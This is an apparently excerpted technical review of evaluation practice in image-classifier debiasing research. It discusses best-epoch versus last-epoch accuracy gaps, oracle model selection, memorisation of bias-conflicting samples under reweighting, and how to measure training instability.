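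### Which published gaps chance error cannot explain

In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, LfF's gap on Colored MNIST is 11.6 points. Chance accounts for at most 0.9 of those points, so at least 10.7 are oracle advantage, give or take the small error in the last-epoch score. DFA, BiasCon and both versions of reweighting have gaps of 5.8 to 9.0 points, which are also far too large to be due to chance. Gradient alignment's gaps are 0.4 points with true annotations and 0.6 with estimated ones, small enough that its true accuracy may not have fallen at all.

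On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gaps for LfF and ECS+GA are between 0.9 and 1.7 points, close to the bound of 1.4. Chance error could account for most of these gaps, though the bound is probably loose here too. BiasCon's drop of nearly eight points is too large for chance error to explain.

The score on Biased CelebA is an average over four groups, so it is steadier than the accuracy on any one group. Even if every group had only 180 test images, the average would have a standard error of about 1.5 points at 80% accuracy, and chance error would add at most 3.7 points to the best of 100 epochs. The gaps for LfF, BiasCon and DFA are all at least 11 points, well above that limit.

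The bound applies to averages, so one run can exceed it by chance. An average gap over three runs that exceeds the bound by a few tenths of a point is not evidence of a real decline.

### What studies of test-set reuse found

Experiments also suggest that chance error is small on large test sets. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much researchers gain by tuning hyperparameters on the test set. For each architecture, they drew new training, validation and test sets from one pool of data 30 times, and each time they trained 30 randomly chosen configurations. Within each draw, they compared the test accuracy of the configuration that did best on the test set with that of the configuration that did best on the validation set.

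On CIFAR-10, the configuration chosen on the test set scored an average of 0.08 to 0.18 points higher, depending on the architecture. In nearly half of the runs, both rules chose the same configuration. The advantage was larger on MRPC, a set of about 4,000 sentence pairs, at 1.0 to 1.6 points. Fregonara and colleagues then rescored the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images. Their scores on this set differed by no more than noise, as expected if the original advantage was due to chance.

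These results offer little reassurance about debiasing, because they come from validation and test sets drawn from the same pool, where the oracle advantage could only be very small. On Colored MNIST and Biased CelebA, the gaps are large and consist mostly of oracle advantage.

Picking the best epoch also reuses the test set, but only mildly, because the test scores don't influence training. For k models chosen without reference to the n test images, Mania and colleagues give a worst error on the order of √(log k / n). If a researcher revises the method after seeing each score, the error can in principle reach the order of √(k / n). For 100 models and 10,000 images, these are about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constants. The worst case seems to be rare in practice. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy generally dropped, but the models that did better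 on the old sets also did better on the new ones.

### Oracle selection in DomainBed

The best evidence on the oracle advantage in isolation comes from domain generalisation, where researchers train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test bed called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets under different rules for choosing a model. One rule chooses the model with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains. Another, the oracle, chooses by accuracy on data from the test domain.

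The oracle, which selected models using images from the test domain, was heavily restricted. Each algorithm got 20 queries, one per random hyperparameter setting. All models trained for the same number of steps, and only the final checkpoint counted, so the oracle could not choose when to stop. It selected on 20% of the test domain's images, and the published score came from the other 80%, so a lucky score on the selection images did not carry over into the result. Using the oracle could even lower the published score. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, ordinary training scored 67.1% with the oracle and 67.5% without it.

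The dataset closest to the debiasing benchmarks is a two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. All nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0% with validation on the training domains, and between 57.6% and 70.2% with the oracle. Switching to the oracle raised the score of ordinary training by 6.5 points. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain, gained 18.4 points and scored well above the others. In the other six datasets, the domains differ in how the images look but probably not in how the images relate to the label. Ordinary training gained 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, but at most 1.4 on the other five. On Rotated MNIST, where the domains differ in the angle of the digits, no algorithm's score changed by more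 than 0.2 points.

Best-epoch scoring has none of DomainBed's restrictions. It queries the test set once per epoch, often 100 or 200 times in a run, and the reported score comes from the same images used to choose the epoch. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that leakage of test information is even more severe under subpopulation shift, where the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. Waterbirds and CelebA have this kind of shift. The paper also counts selection by worst-group validation accuracy as oracle selection if a method is supposed to work without group labels.

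A user may not get the oracle's accuracy even with some labelled data, because the best epoch depends on the mix of images in the test set. Shrestha and colleagues object to tuning on the test distribution partly for this reason. Outside a benchmark, biases can have several sources and change from one setting to another.

### Why the maximum favours volatile methods

If best-epoch scoring raised every method's accuracy by the same amount, comparisons would still be fair. It raises volatile methods more. Suppose two methods both average 80% over 100 epochs, and their accuracy varies from epoch to epoch with standard deviations of 1 and 4 points. If the epochs are independent, the expected best scores are

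80 + 2.5 × 1 = 82.5% and 80 + 2.5 × 4 = 90%.

A user who stopped at an arbitrary epoch would get 80% on average from either method, with more risk from the second. A method with the same 4-point volatility but an average of only 75% would have an expected best score of 85%, still higher than the steady method's. Longer training widens the difference, since going from 100 to 200 epochs adds about a quarter of a point to the steady method's best score and a full point to the volatile one's.

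The calculation is the same whether the fluctuations are chance error or real changes in the network. Correlation between epochs reduces the overstatement. If accuracy drifts so slowly that 100 epochs are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the expected best scores are 81.9% and 87.5%.

Standard deviations of 1 and 4 points are realistic. Kalischek and colleagues report how much accuracy varied over the last 30 epochs of each run. On Edge, their test set of object outlines, accuracy varied by 0.9 points in one run with pAdaIN and by 3.7 in one run with DeepAugment, which trains on images distorted by another network. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy in the same runs varied by only 0.1 and 0.7 points.

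Cawley and Talbot (2010) had already found, in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, that a biased evaluation of older classifiers can favour the least reliable procedure. They examined a common protocol for 13 small datasets, each with up to 100 random splits into training and test data. Researchers tuned a classifier on the first five splits, then used the median of the five settings on every split. Compared with tuning afresh on each split, this lowered the error rate on a heart-disease dataset by 1.01 points for kernel ridge regression but only 0.27 for a Gaussian process classifier. The bias was significantly larger for kernel ridge regression on five of the 13 datasets.

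Cawley and Talbot then deliberately made the tuning of kernel ridge regression less reliable. The resulting loss of accuracy showed up when they retuned on each split, but the median protocol hid it. A median smooths out bad choices, whereas a best-epoch score picks out a good one, but both remove the penalty for unreliability. Cawley and Talbot conclude that a study with a biased protocol is not even internally consistent. This counters the argument that best-epoch comparisons are fair because every method gets the same treatment.

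Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set raised all models' accuracy by similar amounts and left the rankings almost unchanged. One likely reason is that the models varied about equally between repetitions. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between repetitions ranged only from 0.21 to 0.29 points across the eight architectures. For the debiasing methods on Colored MNIST, the gap between best-epoch and last-epoch accuracy varies much more, from 0.4 to 11.6 points, so there is little reason to expect tuning on the test set to preserve their rankings.

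### Best-epoch accuracy as an upper bound

The main defence of best-epoch scores is that they show what accuracy a method can reach. A method may produce a good network during training even if nobody yet knows how to recognise it, and a better selection rule could later make that network usable. If researchers reported only last-epoch accuracy, they might abandon a method only because it trains for too long. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept a version of this argument. They consider an algorithm without a selection method incomplete, but allow that it may be a useful stepping stone and suggest evaluating it with an oracle in the meantime. They interpret the oracle's average advantage of about two points in DomainBed as possible room for improvement.

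The argument supports publishing best-epoch scores, but not treating them as the accuracy a user would get. Upper bounds also don't establish which method is better. If one method can reach at most 87% and another at most 89%, either could be more accurate in use. The ranking of DFA and ECS+Rew, for example, reverses between the best epoch and the last.

Best-epoch accuracy is an upper bound only for the runs that the researchers carried out, and a different learning rate or a longer schedule might do better. It also includes chance error, so on a small test set such as BAR it can be several points above the true accuracy of every checkpoint in the run.

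Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ask researchers to label oracle results as such and to state how they limited access to the test domain, since without a limit one could train on the test data. They also warn against comparing an oracle result with a baseline tuned without one. Fregonara and colleagues want the field to be more tolerant of tuning on the test set, but they also ask authors to disclose it and note that a model tuned on test data has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data.

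## Why accuracy falls after its peak

A network that has begun to recognise digits by their shape can go back to relying on colour, even though the training data and settings stay the same. The evidence suggests that this happens because a large network can memorise the small number of bias-conflicting samples. Under plain reweighting, memorised samples almost stop influencing training, however heavily their loss is weighted. LfF and similar methods have the further weakness that the auxiliary biased model they use to set sample weights can memorise the bias-conflicting samples too.

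### How memorised samples drop out of training

Zhao and colleagues explain the decline under reweighting by measuring how strongly each sample pulls on the network at a given moment. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class (its logit) and converts the scores into probabilities. Let p be the probability of the correct class. Under the cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, and for every other logit it equals that class's probability. Those other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the absolute values of all the derivatives sum to

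(1 − p) + (1 − p) = 2 − 2p.

This sum is the sample's gradient contribution. It is nearly 2 when the network assigns the correct class almost no probability, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

Suppose a training set has 98 bias-aligned and 2 bias-conflicting samples. Plain reweighting multiplies the loss of each bias-aligned sample by 2/98, or 1/49. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1. Later in training, the network might give the correct class a probability of 0.95 on bias-aligned samples and 0.999 on bias-conflicting ones.

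| | Bias-aligned total | Bias-conflicting total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 98 × 1.8 / 49 = 3.6 | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 1 to 1 |
| Later | 98 × 0.1 / 49 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.002 = 0.004 | 50 to 1 |

The sample weights are the same in both rows. The bias-conflicting samples reach a probability of 0.999 sooner because there are only two of them and each has 49 times the weight of a bias-aligned one. The network can get them right by memorising details of those two images, which does not help it with other digits in the wrong colour. Almost all the remaining gradient then comes from the bias-aligned samples. The network can easily raise their probability from 0.95 towards 1 by relying more on colour, so accuracy on new bias-conflicting images falls while training accuracy stays perfect.

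Zhao and colleagues plotted the contributions of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples during training on Colored MNIST, and the curves fit this account. Under reweighting, the two contributions start close together. The bias-conflicting contribution then drops below the bias-aligned one, and unbiased accuracy declines. In vanilla training, the bias-aligned samples dominate from the beginning.

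Zhao and colleagues found that giving the bias-conflicting samples even more relative weight does not reverse the decline, and the example suggests why. If the bias-aligned weights were ten times smaller, the bias-conflicting samples would start ahead by 10 to 1, but they would still end up behind by 5 to 1 if the network reached the same probabilities.

The decline should also be larger when bias-conflicting samples are scarcer, because a network can memorise a smaller set sooner. The full tables in the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues show this pattern on Colored MNIST, where the best-last gap of ECS+Rew (reweighting with estimated annotations) grows from 4.1 points when 95% of the training images are bias-aligned to 9.0 at 98%, 16.8 at 99% and 20.6 at 99.5%. Missed bias-conflicting samples are unlikely to explain this growth, because the share that ECS finds rises from 70.0% to 92.7% over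 the same range. On the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gap grows from 4.8 points at the mildest bias to 9.2 at the most severe, but on the first version it stays between 2.5 and 5.0 points without a clear trend.

### Gradient alignment as a test of the explanation

Gradient alignment (GA) replaces the fixed weight of 1/49 with one that it recomputes for every batch. Bias-conflicting samples keep a weight of 1, and each bias-aligned sample gets

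r = (sum of 1 − p over bias-conflicting samples) / (γ × sum of 1 − p over bias-aligned samples),

where γ is a constant that tilts the balance, like the one in plain reweighting. With γ = 1, the two groups always contribute equally. In the later stage of the example, r is 0.002 / 4.9, or about 1/2,450, which is fifty times smaller than the fixed weight. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1.6 on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, so there the bias-aligned samples contribute about 63% as much as the bias-conflicting ones.

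If imbalance causes the decline, restoring the balance should remove it. On Colored MNIST with true annotations, GA removes nearly all of it, leaving a gap of 0.4 points, while reweighting leaves a gap of 8.7. Both methods used the same network, schedule and annotations, so the difference must come from how they weight the bias-aligned samples.

Besides restoring the balance between the groups, GA cuts their combined contribution, from 0.204 to 0.008 in the example. A network that barely changes cannot lose much accuracy, so GA might work partly as a gradual form of early stopping. However, Zhao and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients and so offsets much of a general shrinkage. This makes the early-stopping explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The weight r also varies widely from batch to batch, because a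 batch of 256 images at 98% contains only about five bias-conflicting ones, and this noise could itself hinder memorisation. A useful control would shrink both groups' contributions by the same factor, matching GA's total without restoring the balance.

The quantity 2 − 2p measures only a sample's pull on the logits, so two samples with the same value can still change the earlier layers of the network by different amounts.

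Two further experiments by Zhao and colleagues bear on the role of balance. In the first, they trained on Colored MNIST for 100 epochs with only the bias-aligned samples, then for another 100 with GA. Unbiased accuracy reached 80.9%, compared with 89.1% when they used GA throughout. Starting with only the bias-conflicting samples gave 87.5%. Early imbalance therefore lowers accuracy, and 100 epochs of balanced training do not fully restore it. In the second experiment, they made the bias-conflicting images extremely rare. With 180 in the training set, reweighting reached 56.0% and GA 68.0%. With 60, reweighting fell to 27.3%, while GA fell only to 60.0%.

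### Why sample weights fade in large networks

Before it came up in debiasing, researchers had noticed that the effect of sample weights fades. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) studied importance weights, which multiply the loss of some samples to correct for a mismatch between the training data and the data of interest. The weights determine which training samples a small model gets wrong, because it can't fit them all. A large network can classify every training sample correctly, so it doesn't have to trade one mistake against another.

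Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random initial parameters. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each model's label was a majority vote over nine runs, but even very large weights clearly had little effect by then.

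A short calculation for a linear classifier with two classes shows how this can happen. Let the margin m be the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the other. For large m, the cross-entropy loss is approximately e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

Weighting a sample by 49 has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln 49, or about 3.9. This is a large change when margins are around 5. But once a classifier gets every training sample right, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its logits, so margins keep growing. At a margin of 100, a shift of 3.9 hardly matters. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of how the effect of weights fades in models that can separate the training data.

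The calculation also fits Byrd and Lipton's findings on regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so limits the margins, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout did not, and it works by randomly switching off units during training rather than by penalising large parameters.

If the effect of the weights faded completely, a reweighted network would reach the same final accuracy as vanilla training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it loses most of its lead. On the 98% version of Colored MNIST, reweighting with true annotations beats vanilla training by 14.3 points at the best epoch and by 5.7 at the last.

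In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect with group DRO, which minimises the training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They used it to train a 50-layer network on CelebA until the network classified every training image correctly. Its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Stopping group DRO after a small fixed number of epochs raised this to 88.3%. A much stronger L2 penalty, which kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, raised it to 86.7%. Neither measure helped ordinary training, which scored 25.0% with early stopping and 37.8% with the stronger penalty. Preventing a perfect fit thus preserves the benefit of giving rare groups more weight in training.

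Group DRO shows that adjusting weights during training is not enough by itself. In the later stage of the worked example, the memorised bias-conflicting samples have the lower loss, so Group DRO would move weight to the bias-aligned samples and widen the imbalance, whereas GA does the opposite.

### A case where fixed weights did not fade

*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2024) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this account. The paper compares two ways of balancing a dataset when the true bias labels are available. Loss weighting scales up the loss on rare samples, as plain reweighting does, while weighted sampling draws those samples more often. Both methods give the network the same average gradient over many batches.

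On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% bias-conflicting samples, weighted sampling did well early and then declined, while loss weighting learned more slowly but kept improving. At the same percentage, Zhao and colleagues found that reweighting with true annotations lost 4.9 points of accuracy after its peak on one version of the dataset and 8.5 on the other.

Do and colleagues suspect that accuracy declines under weighted sampling because the network sees too little variety. This agrees with the memorisation account, since the dataset has only about 250 bias-conflicting images and balanced sampling shows each one a hundred times or more per epoch. Loss weighting shows each image once per epoch and makes very small updates for the bias-aligned majority, so the network may not have reached its peak within the 160 epochs. The two teams also used different networks and corruption strengths, so the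 conflict remains unresolved. The conflicting results do at least show that accuracy under fixed weights does not always decline within a schedule of normal length.

Experiments with unlimited data support the idea that repeating training examples contributes to the fall in accuracy. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial strings of +1 and −1 in which the label and the misleading cue each follow a known rule. The networks got fresh samples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise. Even when the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time, networks trained the ordinary way eventually learned the true rule perfectly, although stronger or simpler cues delayed this.

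Qiu and colleagues also found that networks retain the cue after learning the true rule. Separate groups of neurons handle the two, and the neurons for the cue keep their role. This may help explain why a debiased network can return to relying on colour, since it only has to give more influence to neurons that already detect it.

### When the auxiliary model memorises as well

LfF's weight, L_biased / (L_biased + L_debiased), marks bias-conflicting samples only while the biased model gets them wrong. The bias-conflicting 0 in the earlier example had a weight of 0.8. If both models later memorise it and each has a loss of 0.05 on it, its weight falls to 0.5. Once the two models have equal losses on every sample, all the weights are 0.5, and LfF becomes ordinary training with the loss halved.

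Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, checked whether biased models memorise in this way by training one with ordinary cross-entropy and one with the generalised cross-entropy that LfF uses. One task was to detect smiling in CelebA, where gender and age are the misleading cues. The other was to tell city cars from country cars in UrbanCars, a set of composite images where the background and an added object are the misleading cues. They measured the error rate on each group of training images after every epoch for 30 epochs. The error on all bias-conflicting groups fell with both losses, so generalised cross-entropy did not prevent the memorisation. On CelebA, the ordinary model's error on these groups ended close to zero.

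Hu and colleagues point out that stopping the biased model after an epoch or two is an imperfect remedy, because by then it has not fully learned the cue either. Their training sets have 8,000 images and each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, so about 7,200 images are bias-aligned on both cues if the two are independent. If the biased model got 5% of these wrong, it would wrongly mark 360 images as bias-conflicting, compared with about 800 that really are.

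Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much information the biased model loses. They ranked the training images by how likely each was to be bias-conflicting, and scored the ranking by average precision, which is 100% if all bias-conflicting images come first. On Colored MNIST, the ranking based on the final predictions of a model trained with generalised cross-entropy scored 37.0%. Averaging the model's predictions over all epochs raised the score to 89.3%, so the model had evidently separated bias-conflicting images from the rest well at some point and then stopped. On Biased CelebA, averaging raised the score from 27.8% to 52.1%.

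The quality of the ranking affects the final classifier. When Zhao and colleagues trained GA on annotations from the two rankings, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST was 76.6% with the final predictions and 86.3% with the averaged ones. The difference was smaller on Biased CelebA, at 84.2% and 86.2%. Besides averaging predictions, ECS trains its two biased models only on samples to which they already give a high probability. If one model is confident about a sample and the other is not, ECS reverses the confident model's update so that it unlearns the sample.

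Do and colleagues tracked LfF's accuracy and sample weights during training. On Colored MNIST, accuracy on bias-conflicting test images rose and then fell. The average weight of bias-conflicting training samples relative to bias-aligned ones also rose and then fell, because the biased model's loss eventually fell faster on the bias-conflicting samples. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this relative weight kept rising throughout training. This matches separate experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which LfF's gap was large on Colored MNIST and small on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

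Do and colleagues also tested a version of loss weighting that works without bias labels. It trains a biased model for a limited number of epochs, uses it to compute the sample weights once, and keeps them fixed. On Colored MNIST, this method's accuracy rose steadily on both groups of test images, while LfF's accuracy on the bias-conflicting group declined. LfF's changing weights are therefore a more convincing explanation for its decline on this dataset than the fading effect of fixed weights.

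The cause of LfF's largest drop, on Biased CelebA, is less clear. Hu and colleagues' error curves suggest that the biased model memorises faces quickly. But Do and colleagues got their best results on Biased CelebA by training the biased model for all 160 epochs, which would be surprising if it had memorised most of the bias-conflicting samples long before training ended. The two teams used different tasks, training sets and optimisers, and neither measured LfF's weights in Zhao and colleagues' set-up.

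*Echoes* also proposes a remedy. After each epoch, it halves the weight of every sample that the biased model misclassifies, if the model does reasonably well on that sample's class. The debiased model uses the inverse of these weights. Ten halvings cut a sample's weight to 1/1,024 of its original value, so the biased model is unlikely to memorise it. The biased model's error on bias-conflicting training samples stayed high. For smiling on CelebA, the debiased model had a worst-group accuracy of 58.7% at the last epoch, compared with 35.5% for LfF, but its average accuracy over groups was lower, at 69.5% against 75.0%. *Echoes* also balances the classes, which LfF does not. Without that step, its worst-group accuracy was 54.1%, so most of the improvement comes from other parts of the method.

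### Unstable biased models

A biased model can be an unreliable guide to which samples are bias-conflicting, even before it memorises anything. In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues examined the CelebA images that a single biased classifier gets wrong. The share of these images that are bias-conflicting fluctuated strongly with the learning rate, and it varied by up to four percentage points between runs that differed only in their initial parameters. Which bias-conflicting samples were hard also differed between pairs of such runs.

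Kim and colleagues replace the single model with a committee of classifiers (40 for CelebA), each trained with labels on a random subset of the data. A sample's weight is 1 / (s + 0.02), where s is the share of members that classify it correctly, so the weight is 50 if all members fail and about 1 if all succeed. Unbiased accuracy for hair colour on CelebA was 88.9%, against 84.2% for LfF. The committee accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also starts from features learned without labels, which alone raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.3% to 80.5%.

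PGD is another method that depends on a single biased model. It first trains that model, then draws training samples in proportion to the size of their gradients in the model's last layer. The debiased model starts from the biased model's parameters. On Colored MNIST, Do and colleagues got the best results from PGD when they trained the biased model for one epoch. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, they had to train it for much longer to get the best results, in some cases for more than a hundred epochs.

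The difference probably reflects how quickly the biased model learns the real task. On Colored MNIST with 5% bias-conflicting samples, the biased model classified about 90% of the unbiased test images correctly after ten epochs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% or 1% bias-conflicting samples, its test accuracy barely improved in 160 epochs. Someone facing an unknown bias would not know which case applied. PGD and LfF also varied more between runs on Biased CelebA, with standard deviations of up to 2.2 and 1.6 points, compared with at most 0.4 for loss weighting.

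LfF can also fail abruptly. Do and colleagues ran it three times on Colored MNIST with LeNet5, a small convolutional network without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's internal signals to keep them in a steady range. At some point the biased model's loss jumped into the hundreds on both groups of samples and did not recover. The LfF formula then gives bias-aligned samples weights close to 1 instead of close to 0, and test accuracy drops. Do and colleagues think the rare bias-conflicting samples trigger very large updates because generalised cross-entropy has fitted the model almost entirely to the bias-aligned ones.

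They suggest this could help explain why published scores for LfF differ so much. With 99.5% of the training images bias-aligned, two papers that used plain fully connected networks reported 52.5% and 63.9%, while two that used convolutional networks with batch normalisation reported 90.3% and 91.4%. Batch normalisation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the versions of the dataset also differ in difficulty. Vanilla training reached 80.2% in Do and colleagues' set-up but only 45.4% in Zhao and colleagues'.

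Sudden collapse does not explain well the LfF gaps that Zhao and colleagues measured. Although they used a fully connected network on Colored MNIST, LfF's last-epoch scores at 98% had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points over three runs, and collapses at random moments would normally leave the runs further apart. On Biased CelebA, where LfF's accuracy fell furthest, they used ResNet-18, which includes batch normalisation in its standard form.

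## What the gap does and does not say about instability

By definition, a large best-last gap means that a method's score depends on when training stops, because both scores come from the same run. Zhao and colleagues go further. They write that plain reweighting needs early stopping to do well, "implying that the results are not stable", and they treat gradient alignment's small gaps as evidence of stable results.

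Instability can mean that accuracy declines smoothly after its peak, jumps up and down from epoch to epoch, or ends at a different level when the training is repeated. The gap combines the effects of the decline and the jumps without separating them, and it is a poor measure of how much final accuracy varies between runs.

A small gap doesn't prove stability either, because it compares only two epochs. If accuracy climbs to 88%, drops to 70% and recovers to 88% by the end, the gap is zero, although stopping at the low point would have left accuracy 18 points lower. The gap is also zero if accuracy is still rising when training ends.

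### Splitting the gap in two

The tail average (mean accuracy over the last n epochs) splits the gap into two parts:

best − last = (best − tail average) + (tail average − last).

The gap between best-epoch and last-epoch accuracy is the sum of two parts. The first is how far the peak rises above the run's typical accuracy in the tail. The second is how far the final checkpoint falls below that typical accuracy, and it is negative if the final checkpoint is above it. Over many runs, the second part averages about zero if accuracy has levelled off, but it stays positive if accuracy is still falling during the tail.

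Consider three made-up runs of 100 epochs, with a tail of 20 epochs. All three are still climbing for the first 19 epochs.

- **Decline:** accuracy peaks at 88% at epoch 20, loses 0.2 points per epoch until epoch 60, and then stays at 80%.
- **Fluctuation:** accuracy moves up and down around 84% with a standard deviation of 1.65 points. Its highest value is 88% and its last is 81%.
- **Flat:** the network relies on the misleading cue throughout, and accuracy stays within half a point of 60%.

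| Run | Best | Tail average | Last | Gap | Best − tail | Tail − last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 88 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Fluctuation | 88 | 84 | 81 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Flat | 60.5 | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two runs have nearly the same gap for different reasons. In the declining run, the network gets worse, and training for 60 epochs or more gives 80% accuracy. In the fluctuating run, the network is no worse on average at epoch 100 than at epoch 30. Three of the seven points in its gap come from bad luck at the final epoch, and stopping one epoch earlier might have given 85%.

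A small gap is a good sign only if accuracy is also high. The flat run has the smallest gap but is by far the worst model. On the 98% version of Colored MNIST, vanilla training barely declines after its peak but still ends up less accurate than LfF, which declines a lot.

Kalischek and colleagues published enough detail on texture bias to apply part of this split to real runs. They list the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the last 30 epochs for each of ten ERM runs. The table combines these with the best-epoch scores, and its last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) standard deviation within a run.

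| Test set | Best | Tail average | Best − tail | Standard deviation within a run's tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 50.8 | 46.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Edge | 32.6 | 22.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| Cue-Conflict | 26.4 | 22.1 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

If accuracy had fluctuated this much around a constant level for all 100 epochs, the best epoch would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above that level, or 5.2 points on Silhouette, 5.7 on Edge and 1.7 on Cue-Conflict. Fluctuation alone could therefore explain the gap on Silhouette, but not the gaps on Edge and Cue-Conflict. On those two test sets, accuracy was either generally higher or more variable earlier in training. The gaps on Silhouette and Cue-Conflict are similar, at 4.0 and 4.3 points, so the size of the gap alone does not show whether fluctuation could explain it.

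### What else changes the gap

**Training length.** If the declining run had stopped at epoch 30, its gap would have been 2 points instead of 8. Published training lengths differ enough to affect the gap. On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, Do and colleagues for 120, and Zhao and colleagues for 200. On CelebA, they trained for 50, 160 and 100 epochs respectively. Gaps from these papers can't be compared with each other, even for the same method on the same dataset. Dividing by the number of epochs doesn't help, because accuracy rarely falls at a constant rate. The declining run, for example, has the same gap at epoch 60 as at epoch 100.

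The same number of epochs can mean different amounts of training. Do and colleagues used 39,998 training images for Biased CelebA with 1% bias-conflicting samples, but 19,998 for the version with 5%. With batches of 256 images, 160 epochs is about 25,000 weight updates in the first case and half as many in the second.

**Testing frequency.** The best-last gap is a special case of drawdown, an economics term for the drop from the highest point so far. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) base one of their reliability measures on drawdown and warn that it is comparable only between experiments that test equally often. How much testing frequency matters depends on the shape of the curve. Testing every tenth epoch would not change the gap of the declining run, which peaks at epoch 20. A run like the fluctuating one would on average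 show a peak of about 86.5% instead of 88%.

Many schedules cut the learning rate at fixed epochs. This makes the weight updates smaller, which usually reduces fluctuations, and a cut just after the peak could hold a declining network near its best accuracy. The gap would then partly reflect the schedule. Do and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 80 and 120 on Biased CelebA and BAR, but not on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. These cuts don't guarantee steady accuracy, though. Kalischek and colleagues' default schedule cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 30, 60 and 90, so it was at most a hundredth of its initial value during the last 30 epochs, but ERM's accuracy on Edge still varied by 2.3 points.

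**Test-set size.** On a small test set, chance error raises the best score and with it the gap. A large test set reduces that error but doesn't remove fluctuations in which many predictions change together. Suppose each of N predictions has variance v from one checkpoint to another, and any two predictions have correlation r. The variance of the accuracy is then

v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N.

With 10,000 images and v = 0.1 (a prediction that is right about 89% of the time), the standard deviation of the accuracy is 0.3 points if the predictions are independent. A correlation of 0.01 between predictions raises it to 3.2 points, and adding more images of the same kind would hardly lower it.

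Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* that such correlations are the main source of instability on several language test sets, including HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly infers that one sentence follows from another because they share words. Debiasing benchmarks probably behave similarly. If a network relies slightly more on colour, it may start to misclassify many digits of the same wrong colour at once.

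The last-epoch score comes from one set of weights, and nearby checkpoints can score quite differently. *Average of Pruning* (2023) reports that a classifier's ability to detect inputs unlike its training data changes sharply late in training, and therefore calls the final checkpoint unreliable. In *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026), Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues trained a detector of faked face images whose validation accuracy ranged over 5.34 points in the later part of a single run. Their schedule made one more block of the network trainable every two epochs, which may have added to the swings. Averaging over runs reduces this noise only slowly. The mean last-epoch score of three runs with similar swings would still have a standard deviation of about one point.

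The gap in overall accuracy can miss changes that go in opposite directions for different groups of images. When Do and colleagues ran LfF on Colored MNIST, accuracy on bias-aligned test images fell and then rose, while accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose and then fell. Overall accuracy mostly followed the bias-conflicting images, which are far more numerous in that test set. On a two-class test set with equal numbers of each, the changes could cancel out. If accuracy on bias-conflicting images drops from 75% to 65% while accuracy on bias-aligned images rises from 85% to 95%, overall accuracy stays at 80%. The gap would be zero even though the model had become more biased, so it should also be computed for bias-conflicting or worst-group accuracy.

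### Variation within a run and between runs

Kalischek and colleagues distinguish variation between nearby checkpoints of one run from variation between independent runs. They note that some authors acknowledge the second kind but few discuss the first. They also note that the two have different sources and need different treatment. Training more networks gives a better estimate of a method's average accuracy, but it doesn't make any one network's accuracy steadier from epoch to epoch.

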